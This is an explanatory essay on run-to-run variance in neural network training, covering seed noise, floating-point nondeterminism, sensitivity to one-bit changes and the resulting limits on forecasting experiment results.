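# Run-to-run variance in neural network training as a limit on predicting outcomes

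## What differs between two runs of the same recipe

Two neural networks trained with the same program, data and settings usually differ in their weights, slightly in their test scores, and occasionally a lot in their behaviour. This is called run-to-run variance. Part of every machine-learning result is therefore due to chance, which affects how experiments should be interpreted. It also limits how well a result can be predicted before training, because knowing the full procedure is not enough to predict the effect of chance.

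A *recipe* is everything a researcher chooses about training: the architecture of the network, the data, the amount of computation and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each adjustment to the network. A *run* is one execution of a recipe and produces one trained model.

### A training run, step by step

A neural network consists of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) describes training a small language model of 163 million weights, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, on eight rented graphics processors (GPUs) in just under three and a half hours.

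The program begins by giving the weights random values. If all units started out identical, they would receive identical updates and stay identical. The program then takes a batch, a small group of text passages from the training data, usually in shuffled order, and computes the probability that the network assigns to each next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a single number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the text. The program uses the loss to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. Thomas's program processed 3.26 billion tokens this way. After training, the researcher measures the loss on text that was not used in the updates. This is called the test loss, or the validation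 loss if researchers also use it to choose between recipes.

For language models, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.671 nats, typical of Thomas's runs, corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 39 for the right token. Lowering the loss by 0.014 nats raises that probability from 2.55% to 2.58%. People compete over even smaller differences in the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to bring a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes a record attempt that cut 30 of 1,440 scheduled steps and still ended with a loss 0.00076 nats lower.

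Researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to measure what a model can do. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right, and it varies between runs, as the loss does. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of one recipe, each with new initial weights and a new data order, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks.

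Thomas's run was an example of pretraining, which starts from random weights and uses a large body of general text. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model's weights and uses a smaller, more specific set of examples. Reinforcement learning for language models also usually starts from a pretrained model, but it does not need example answers to copy. The model produces its own answers, a program or a second model grades them, and the updates make highly graded answers more likely.

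### Where chance enters

Computers calculate random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Bethard (2022) writes in *We need to talk about random seeds* that this sequence typically decides the initial weights, and may also decide which examples go into each batch and which units dropout switches off. The table lists these and the other places where two runs of the same recipe can differ.

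| Source of chance | What varies between runs | Does the seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The values from which training starts; in fine-tuning, only those of any newly added parts | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when each batch comes | Yes |
| Dropout | Which units the program switches off for a step, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them | Yes |
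| Augmentation | How the program crops, flips or otherwise alters each training image | Yes |
| Noise in the training task | The random values that the program mixes into images when it trains some image generators | Yes |
| Sampled answers | Which answers the model produces for grading in reinforcement learning | Only if the computation behind them repeats exactly |
| Rounding on parallel hardware | The last digits of sums | No |

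The last row is there because GPUs add many numbers at once and round as they go, so the result depends on the order of the additions, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains. For this reason, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) say in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* that controlling the seed makes an experiment deterministic only "with some exceptions". In Thomas's case, however, a second run with the same seed, on a different machine more than a month later, gave weights identical to the last bit.

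Fine-tuning has fewer random choices than pretraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices beside them. The seed determined only the starting values of one kind of added matrix and the order of the data.

Whether the random seed counts as part of the recipe depends on the purpose. Bethard treats it as another hyperparameter and wants researchers to tune it like the rest, which makes sense for someone who needs the single best model. A forecaster should treat the seed as separate from the recipe. Bethard concedes that nobody has an intuitive explanation of why one seed should beat another, so knowing that the next run will use seed 67 doesn't help predict its result.

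### One recipe, five results

Thomas had tested a series of changes to a baseline recipe, with one run for each, and began to suspect that some of the gains were luck. To check, Thomas reran the unchanged baseline with other seeds. In some of these runs, Thomas set the seed again after the program had drawn the initial weights, to vary those weights separately from the randomness in the rest of training.

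| Recipe | Seed for the initial weights | Second seed | Test loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42 | none | 3.6915 |
| Baseline | 22 | none | 3.6735 |
| Baseline | 67 | none | 3.6536 |
| Baseline | 23 | 23 | 3.6739 |
| Baseline | 67 | 23 | 3.6643 |
| Baseline with gradient clipping | 42 | none | 3.678 |

The mean of the five baseline losses is 3.6714. Their standard deviation tells how far a result typically lies from that mean. To get it, subtract the mean from each loss, square the differences, add them up, divide by one less than the number of runs and take the square root:

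s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

Here the squares add up to 0.000783, a quarter of that is 0.000196, and the square root of that is 0.014 nats. If results follow a bell curve, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

These are estimates of two quantities that nobody observes directly. The *true mean* (μ) is the average result the recipe would give over unlimited runs, and the *seed noise* (σ) is the standard deviation across runs that differ only in their random choices. With five runs, the estimate of σ could easily be off by a third in either direction. The five runs are also not fully independent, because two of them started from the same initial weights.

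The last row of the table shows the rival recipe, which uses gradient clipping, a cap on the size of the gradient that keeps one unusual batch from moving the weights too far. Its result was 0.014 nats better than the first baseline run but 0.007 nats worse than the mean of all five, and four of the five baseline runs beat it. The comparison with the first run is somewhat fairer than the others because both began from the same initial weights, but two more baseline runs from those weights reached 3.6814 and 3.6805, which nearly erases clipping's advantage. Thomas wanted to know the *effect* (δ), the difference between the true means of the two recipes, and one run of the clipping recipe is not enough to tell whether it is a gain or a loss. Another of Thomas's changes, a learning rate that varies on a schedule during training, gave 3.602, which is about five standard deviations below the baseline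 mean and can't plausibly be explained by luck.

A common mistake with the first comparison is to conclude that recipe B is worse than recipe A because A scored *x* and B scored *y*. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* explains that this assumes a second run of A would score *x* again. The paper's researchers admit that they had made all their claims this way without testing the assumption. Bethard reviewed 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

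In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) objected to reporting only one run and trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. It ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that Picard thought reviewers at selective conferences would accept as an advance. Finding such extremes takes many runs, and the gap between best and worst keeps widening as runs are added, while the standard deviation stabilizes. The standard deviation is therefore a better guide to what one more run is likely to do.

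Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments on image classification and time-series forecasting, each with 100 seeds. The results often did not follow a bell curve, especially for time series. Some recipes with a good average occasionally produced a run far worse than the rest. For those recipes, it is misleading to assume that about 68% of runs fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two, and a handful of runs may well miss the bad case.

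If researchers knew which random choice produces the spread, they might be able to hold it fixed. Thomas concluded that the initial weights matter most, but the evidence is thin. Three runs that shared their initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats, and three that varied them while keeping the later seed fixed had one of 0.009. (Thomas's figures for both are larger because they omit the division by the number of runs.) With only three runs in each group, the difference between the two standard deviations could be due to chance.

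*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same test on a language model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 nats when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, the squares of their standard deviations would add, and the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs are few for such a comparison, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in an image generator. It scored the output by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The standard deviation of FID was 0.438 when everything varied, 0.336 when only the noise in the training task did, 0.294 when only the initial weights did, and 0.221 when only the data order did. In both studies, any one source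 produced at least half of the full spread, so fixing one source and leaving the others free removes much less of the noise than one might expect.

### Why anyone would forecast a training run

AI research advances largely by training models and looking at the results. Thomas's runs cost more than $50 each, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. As Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it, and can spend the computing budget on experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

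TasteVal tests research judgement by having an AI model or a human expert propose experiments, which a fixed coding agent then carries out. As part of the test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to forecast the scores of 1,173 such experiments. They note that no forecaster could get every score exactly right, because training and scoring are noisy and the coding agent may turn one description into two correct but slightly different programs. By the definitions used here, those programs are two recipes, and a forecaster who has read only the description does not know which one will run. The unavoidable error therefore depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on σ.

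In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the run-to-run spread in their first experiment and later threw out any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that took the same test, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

A forecaster faces the same noise. Even someone who knew everything about a recipe except how its next run will turn out would predict that run with some error. Even if that error is large, it does not settle whether running experiments is better than forecasting them, because a single run is only one draw from the recipe's possible results. A researcher who trains one model to learn the recipe's true mean will typically miss it by about σ.

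## How small differences grow, and what fixing the seed achieves

Using the same seed every time often does not remove chance from training on ordinary hardware. Rounding can make two runs with the same seed differ in their last digits, and training enlarges these differences until the models differ about as much as models trained from different seeds. Engineers can make training exactly repeatable, though somewhat slower, but this may not make the result predictable.

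### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited count of significant digits. The format bfloat16, which is common in training, keeps eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, but the computer rounds this back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258. With ⊕ for addition followed by rounding:

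(256 ⊕ 1) ⊕ 1 = 256, but 256 ⊕ (1 ⊕ 1) = 258

More precise formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ − 10⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result is 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 10⁻⁶ if it subtracts the large numbers first.

Training consists largely of long sums. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the gradient for each weight adds up contributions from the whole batch. A GPU splits such a sum among many processors and then combines their results. Some *kernels*, the programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, let each processor add its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from one execution to the next. Qiang and colleagues examined this in attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a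 text. They computed the same gradient ten times with a fast kernel of this kind. The largest deviation averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every position could draw on the whole text and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when it could draw only on what came before. With a fixed order of addition, the deviation was exactly zero.

This race between processors only partly explains *nondeterminism*, the differences that remain when every seed is fixed, though it is the usual explanation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, notes that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices a thousand times and return identical bits every time. The kernels used for inference, which is running a finished model to produce answers, contain no such race, yet users get varying answers even when the model always picks the most probable token. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026)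 summarizes the post's finding that the main cause is kernels grouping their additions differently for different batch sizes. A server processes each request together with whatever else has arrived, so the additions for the same question can be grouped differently at busy and quiet times. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by always splitting the sum the same way.

Pretraining recipes normally fix the batch size, so rounding differences caused by varying batch sizes matter less there. They matter again in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. A rounding difference that changes one token also changes the rest of the answer, and therefore the next update.

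The number of GPUs also affects the result. Large models are often spread over several GPUs, each of which computes part of a sum, and four GPUs group the additions differently from eight. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes this difference with kernels that always combine the partial sums in the same tree-shaped order.

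Even the random choices can depend on the machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each generate a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed. Conventional data-loading programs also change the order of the batches when the number of GPUs changes. A seed therefore identifies a particular run only if the hardware and software are also known.

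### What repeatable training costs

Donaghy and colleagues separate two guarantees that people often confuse. Determinism means that the same machine with the same software always returns the same result, and most machine-learning frameworks offer a mode for it. Reproducibility, in their sense, means that different kinds of hardware agree to the last bit. To achieve this, they wrote their own versions of the basic operations:

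- Every sum has one fixed order on all hardware.
- The calculation a × b + c always rounds twice, because some machines would otherwise round only once.
- Numbers extremely close to zero become zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs already treat them that way.
- Each random number comes directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so it doesn't matter how many processors share the work.

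They trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights in this way and published its intermediate states. Anyone can recompute a single training step on a home computer and check that the result matches the published one, which makes it possible to verify that nobody added undisclosed data to the run. The fixed order makes the program slower than one that lets each machine add numbers in whichever order is fastest on that machine.

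Determinism on a single kind of machine also slows training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen report that it reduces speed by about 15% in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. For the gradient computation in attention, Qiang and colleagues report a speed loss of up to 37.9%, because processors have to wait their turn to add. The team rearranged the work so that fewer processors wait, which made this computation up to 1.28 times as fast and sped up a whole block of the network by about 5% on average. They write that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry. *Pre-training under infinite compute* also used deterministic training for most of its runs, on Google's TPU chips.

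Reinforcement learning is harder to make reproducible because one program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates. If the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, the answers effectively come from a slightly different model than the one being updated. According to *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), making both programs add numbers in the same order can reduce training throughput by up to 91%. This is partly because a shared order rules out some ways of dividing the work, such as splitting each text according to its final length, which isn't fixed until generation ends.

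### From one bit to a different model

Rounding errors matter because they grow during training, as each update depends on the current weights. A small change in one weight slightly alters the network's outputs and therefore the gradient, so after one update many other weights differ as well. The next gradient reflects all of those differences.

Whether a gap between two copies of a network grows depends on the shape of the loss. Consider a direction in which the loss has curvature *h*, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. For plain gradient descent, a small gap *d* between the copies changes in one step to approximately

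d′ = (1 − ηh) d

The gap shrinks in a gentle valley, where ηh is between 0 and 2. It grows where the loss curves downward, as on a ridge (*h* below zero), and in valleys so steep that updates overshoot and land farther from the bottom than they started (ηh above 2). A gap that grew by 1% per step would increase ten-millionfold in about 1,620 steps.

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, for 500 epochs, or passes through the training images. They fixed all the seeds and switched off nondeterminism in cuDNN. They then repeated the run after changing a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one epoch, the two networks had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56%. After three epochs, the accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85%.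 By the end, both networks had reached about 90%, only 0.12 points apart.

They made the one-bit change in 100 runs, picking a different random weight each time, and compared the spread in results with that of 100 runs in which every source of randomness varied. The table shows this comparison for several networks. Disagreement is the share of test items on which two models from the same group give different answers. The language model's spread is in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The ImageNet figures come from 20 runs per group.

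| Network and data | Standard deviation, everything varies | Standard deviation, one bit changed | Disagreement, everything varies | Disagreement, one bit changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-layer classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 points | 0.21 points | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 18-layer classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 points | 0.13 points | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 18-layer classifier, ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.10 points | 0.09 points | 20.7% | 20.6% |
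| Small classifier, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.046 points | 0.035 points | 0.56% | 0.30% |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank (news text) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 17.4% | 17.7% |

Except on the easy digit task, changing one bit made two models disagree about as often as changing every source of randomness. The spread in accuracy was of the same order, though somewhat smaller in some cases. In linear models, which have no hidden layers, a one-bit change did not alter a single test prediction. Their loss has no ridges, so with a suitable learning rate the gap between two runs does not grow. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

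Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated the effect by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs on CIFAR-10, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. In short training runs, altering the weight produced less disagreement than changing the seed (7.0–7.5% versus about 8.5%), so the tiny change apparently needs longer training to have its full effect.

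These results explain why fixing the seed alone often reduces variance so little. When Summers and Dinneen fixed every seed and left only cuDNN nondeterministic, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 points. When they made cuDNN deterministic and changed the initial weights for every run, it was 0.23. If a researcher fixes the seed but uses nondeterministic kernels, accuracy can still vary nearly as much as it does across seeds, and deterministic kernels do little to reduce the spread across seeds.

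### When the paths separate

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues later identified when training is most sensitive to small changes (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025). They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end with identical batches and deterministic arithmetic. To see how far apart the copies had ended up, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If the mixtures have a much higher loss than the two networks, a *barrier* separates the networks and they lie in different low-loss regions.

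Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier for a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. The same change had a much smaller effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large disturbance, a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Making the network wider and shallower and raising the learning rate more slowly at first made training steadier, but even together these measures did not remove the sensitivity at the start. Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the copies had learned the same function with their units in a different order. Reordering the units to match did not lower the barriers, so the networks probably compute different functions.

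They also tested the formula for the growth of small gaps. If its growth factor stayed the same throughout training, the distance between the copies would increase exponentially, but it did not. The formula therefore explains how a gap can start to grow, but not how it changes over a whole run.

Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialized ones, but more pretraining did not always increase stability. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks.

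*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) had applied a harsher test, in which the two copies also saw their data in different orders after the split. For two classifiers of small images, the copies ended in the same low-loss region if the split came after 3% and 1.5% of training, respectively. For two classifiers trained on ImageNet, the split had to come after 20% and 16%. After this point, only the region a run ends in is settled.

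Summers and Dinneen kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when the choices had differed from the start, and the spread shrank only gradually as the split moved later. The split at epoch 50 came 10% of the way through training, well after a similar network in the 2019 experiment had settled into its region. Two networks in the same region can still classify individual test examples differently, so their accuracies can differ too.

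### Why the sources do not add up

Sensitivity also explains the odd result that the initial weights and the data order each seem to cause most of the variation. Suppose we throw two dice, add the numbers and keep only the remainder after division by six. The remainder takes all six values equally often, whether both dice vary or either one is fixed.

The same reasoning can be applied to training. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has three parts: *I* depends on the initial weights alone, *D* on the data order alone, and *C* on the combination of the two. Fixing the data order removes only *D*, because the initial weights can still combine with that one order in many ways. Fixing the initial weights likewise removes only *I*. The standard deviations from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, about 0.0076 nats for varying initial weights, 0.0072 for varying data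 order and 0.0082 for both, then give:

- I + C = 5.78 × 10⁻⁵
- D + C = 5.20 × 10⁻⁵
- I + D + C = 6.74 × 10⁻⁵

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives *C* = 4.24 × 10⁻⁵, or 63% of the total. The initial weights alone account for 23% and the data order alone for 14%. If the sources acted independently, *C* would be zero.

With five runs per condition, these shares are very rough, and the figures alone don't rule out that the sources are independent. Larger experiments on image classifiers do rule it out. In Summers and Dinneen's 14-layer network, the initial weights, the data order, the random alterations of the images and cuDNN each produced a standard deviation between 0.22 and 0.25 points. Independent sources of that size would combine to about 0.47, but the measured standard deviation was 0.26 when everything varied. Jordan used 4,000 runs per condition and found a standard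 deviation of 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when everything did.

Those runs lasted 64 epochs. After a single epoch, each source alone gave 25–40% less variance than all three together, so part of the effect was still specific to its source. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained its language models for 16 epochs, so they resemble the long runs more than most language-model pretraining does. Thomas's models were trained on far more text relative to their size, so the hint that their initial weights mattered most could be real.

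### Determined but not predictable

Suppose that a laboratory pays for deterministic kernels and announces the seed in advance. The result of the run is then fixed before the run begins. It seems to follow that there is no uncertainty left and that a good enough forecaster could predict the result exactly. The case against this conclusion goes as follows:

1. Given the recipe, seed, software and hardware, deterministic training can produce only one result.
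2. The seed influences that result through the random values it generates and everything that training then does with them.
3. Training magnifies even one-bit differences, so a calculation that only approximates the run will lose track of what this particular seed does.
4. The only known calculation that follows the run exactly is the run itself.
5. A forecaster who can't afford the run therefore gains little or nothing from knowing the seed.

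The best prediction such a forecaster can make is the true mean μ, which will typically miss by about σ. An oracle forecaster, who knows the whole distribution of results but not which one comes next, would miss by the same amount. Similarly, a distant digit of π is the same every time anyone computes it, but a person who hasn't computed it can do no better than give each possible digit a one in ten chance.

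The first two premises are hard to dispute, since bit-for-bit replays exist and the seed has no other way to affect training. The fourth is only that nobody knows a shortcut. No one has proved that none exists, and someone may yet find a property of the initial weights that takes little compute to measure and predicts the final score.

The claim about magnification is more open to challenge because it holds more strongly for some networks than others. In Summers and Dinneen's digit classifier, one-bit changes produced a standard deviation of 0.0011 in the loss, compared with 0.0022 when everything varied, which is only a quarter of the variance. Most of the seed's effect on the loss survived a small disturbance, so an approximate calculation might capture some of it. In their 14-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, the standard deviations were 0.0068 and 0.0072, so an approximation could capture almost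 none of the seed's effect.

A forecaster could also train for part of the run and extrapolate. This helps with learning about the recipe, such as whether training is going to fail, but is less useful for learning about the seed. In the experiment that kept the first 50 of 500 epochs identical, nearly all of the spread in accuracy arose afterwards, so even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the network at epoch 50 would have been left with nearly the full σ. In the one-bit experiment, a gap of more than ten points after three epochs had almost vanished by the end. More of the outcome is settled later in training, but by then the forecaster has used most of the run's compute.

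Another option is to use the same seed for a run that needs less computation, such as one with a smaller network, a shorter schedule or less precise arithmetic. A smaller network has fewer weights, so the same seed no longer gives it the same starting point. Less precise arithmetic keeps the starting point but introduces small disturbances that training magnifies. Jordan reports that changing the numerical precision of just the first step had a similar effect to altering one weight. After long training, the less precise run would then be close to a random draw from the results the recipe can produce.

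Even a moderately informative cheap run would not help much. If its luck has a correlation of ρ with that of the full run, and the two are related linearly, the forecaster's remaining error is

σ √(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5, this is still 87% of σ. For Thomas's baseline, the typical error would fall from 0.014 to 0.012 nats. Halving it would require a correlation of about 0.87. None of these experiments measured this correlation directly. It is most likely to be useful for short training runs, in which two networks with the same seed stay more alike. Many language models see most of their data only once, so the argument seems strong for image classifiers that pass through their data many times, but less certain for large-scale pretraining.

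### Repeating one seed

Exact repetition has other uses. Engineers can replay a run to learn why its loss suddenly rose, and auditors can check that a published model came from the stated data. Training two recipes with the same seed may also cancel some of the noise in comparing them, but only to the extent that the two runs stay alike.

Fixing the seed does not help anyone estimate what the recipe usually achieves. Thomas's baseline, run deterministically with seed 42, would give a loss of 3.6915 nats every time. Ten such runs would have a standard deviation of zero, which might look like great precision, but they would amount to only one sample of the recipe's results. That sample would also be worse than average, since the mean loss over Thomas's five baseline runs was 0.020 nats lower. The result with seed 42 would also give no hint of the result with seed 43, because the generator turns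 neighboring seeds into unrelated sequences, and training can drive apart even two networks that start with only one weight different. A researcher has to run the recipe with other seeds to learn how much its results vary.

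## What it means for noise to set a floor on prediction

When a researcher runs the same recipe with several seeds, the spread of the results limits how well anyone can predict the next one. The *floor* is the smallest expected error that any forecaster can reach on a given target with given information. The same noisy recipe can have a high floor for one target and none for another.

Many papers use the similar term "noise floor" for the noise itself. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, uses it for the standard deviation of an agent's success rate over three executions. The floor on prediction depends on seed noise, which is a property of the training recipe, but also on the question and how the answer is scored.

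### Good recipes and lucky runs

Suppose a researcher lists many candidate recipes for Thomas's small language model and trains each of them once. The losses will differ because some recipes are better than others, and because some runs are luckier than others. The law of total variance separates the two:

Var(Y) = V + σ²

Here *Y* is the result of one run, *V* is the variance of the true means across recipes, and σ² is the squared seed noise within a recipe, averaged across recipes if some are noisier than others. The two variances add because the seed's effect averages to zero within every recipe, which makes it uncorrelated with the recipe's true mean. The law doesn't require a normal distribution.

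Suppose σ is 0.014 nats for every recipe, as in Thomas's five baseline runs, and the true means have a standard deviation of 0.028 nats. Then *V* is 0.000784, σ² is 0.000196 and their sum is 0.00098. A forecaster who knows only the list's average and always predicts it has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.031 nats.

The oracle forecaster, which knows each recipe's distribution of results, does better. If it predicts the number *f*, its expected squared error is

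E(Y − f)² = σ² + (μ − f)²

Predicting μ removes the second term, but no choice of *f* affects the first. The oracle's root-mean-square error is therefore σ, or 0.014 nats. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) apply the same formula to forecasts about people. They call the first term irreducible error and the second learning error.

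The size of the floor depends on the scoring rule. If the score is the average absolute error, the best prediction is the median, the value that half of the results exceed. For a bell curve, the median equals the mean, and the expected error is √(2/π) σ, about 0.80σ, which is 0.011 nats in the example. The ratio of expected error to σ can be very different for other distributions. If a recipe scores 90 in nine runs out of ten and 10 in the other, its true mean is 82 and its seed noise is 24 points. Always predicting 90 gives an expected absolute error of 8 points, a third of σ, while predicting the true mean gives 14.4.

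### From floors to ceilings

Researchers often report how closely forecasts track the results instead of how large the errors are. The same limit is then a *noise ceiling*, the highest score a forecaster can reach.

Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance. For the oracle, this is

1 − σ² / (V + σ²) = V / (V + σ²)

which is 0.80 in the example. The highest possible correlation between forecasts and results is the square root of this, 0.89. A forecaster who explains 60% of the variance has therefore captured three quarters of what anyone could explain from the recipe.

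This ceiling depends on which recipes are selected as well as on the noise. If all the candidates are minor variations on one design, with true means that spread by only 0.007 nats, the ceiling falls to 0.20. The oracle's error is still 0.014 nats, but there is much less variation for it to explain. Low explained variance on a set of very similar experiments is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is bad.

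Another common task is to name the winner of two runs, one from each of two recipes. Their results differ by δ on average, and the variance of the difference is 2σ², because both runs contribute noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and the runs are independent, the better recipe wins with probability

Φ( δ / (√2 σ) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. No forecaster can beat the strategy of always naming the better recipe, so this is the ceiling on accuracy. It is 64% for an effect of 0.5σ, 76% for an effect of σ and 92% for an effect of 2σ. In the example, two recipes whose true means are 0.014 nats apart have a ceiling of 76%. For pairs drawn at random from the whole list, the average ceiling is ½ + arcsin(√0.80)/π, or 85%, provided that the true means also follow a bell curve.

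For yes-or-no questions, forecasters usually state a probability *q*, and the Brier score is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

For a yes-or-no question, the oracle answers with the true probability *p* and still expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). Suppose the question is whether the next run will reach a loss of 3.66 nats or less. If the recipe's true mean is 3.674, one standard deviation too high, the run has a 16% chance of succeeding and the floor is 0.13. If the true mean is exactly 3.66, the floor is 0.25, the same score a forecaster who knows nothing would get by always answering 50%. When the question is which of two runs will win, and the favorite has a 76% chance, the floor is 0.18.

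### One recipe, many floors

These limits apply to single runs. An average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, so it is easier to predict. The table gives the oracle's error in the example for several targets. The last three rows compare two recipes whose true means are 0.014 nats apart.

| Target | Oracle's error |
|---|---|
| Loss of the next run | 0.014 nats |
| Average loss of the next five runs | 0.006 nats |
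| True mean of the recipe | 0 |
| Winner of two single runs | Wrong 24% of the time |
| Winner of two five-run averages | Wrong 6% of the time |
| Recipe with the better true mean | Never wrong |

The share of a forecaster's error that can be blamed on noise also depends on whether the target is a single run or an average of several. *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (2020) presents a formula for the error rate of image classifiers with some of their weights removed. Its predictions deviated from the measured error rates by 5.8%, and three repeats with different seeds varied by 3.4%, so the researchers attributed a significant portion of the deviation to noise. The ratio of the squares of these figures gives a share of about a third, which would be right if each prediction were compared with a single run. An average of three runs would vary by only 2.0%, which would reduce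 the share to 11%, and this is probably closer to the truth because the predictions were compared with mean error rates.

The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. For squared error, it is the average variance left in the result given that information. More information can lower the floor but never raise it. In the example, knowing only the average of the list leaves an error of 0.031 nats, and knowing the recipe leaves 0.014. Also knowing the seed brings the error to zero if training is deterministic, but only for a forecaster who has enough compute to do the run.

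Early results are a third kind of information. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected the losses of 485 pretrained models to study scaling laws, formulas that use smaller models or shorter training to predict the results of larger or longer runs. It found that researchers can usually estimate a model's final loss from about the first third of its training. But the best scaling-law predictions typically missed by around 4% of the loss. For Thomas's model this would be 0.15 nats, ten times the seed noise, which is too rough to tell researchers much about whether the run has been lucky.

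Choshen and colleagues also regard an error of 4% as about the best to expect from a scaling law, partly because the reported variation between restarts of the same model reaches 3.5%. This seems too pessimistic as a general limit, because 3.5% is the top of the reported range and the seed noise of Thomas's baseline is only 0.4% of its loss. Forecasts for training recipes with little seed noise should have to meet a stricter standard.

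Uncertainty is called *aleatoric* if it comes from chance and *epistemic* if it comes from a lack of knowledge. According to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a change of context can turn one into the other. Seed noise, for example, is aleatoric for someone who has only the training recipe, but becomes epistemic if they also have the seed and enough compute to replay the run.

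### Ignorance, ambiguity and the test

A forecaster's large error doesn't prove that the floor is high. Lundberg and colleagues studied a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict teenagers' school grades from 12,942 survey answers collected before age ten. The best entry explained 19% of the variance. They then interviewed 40 of the families. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for one boy, but he reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age nine could have recorded this, and a better algorithm would not have helped.

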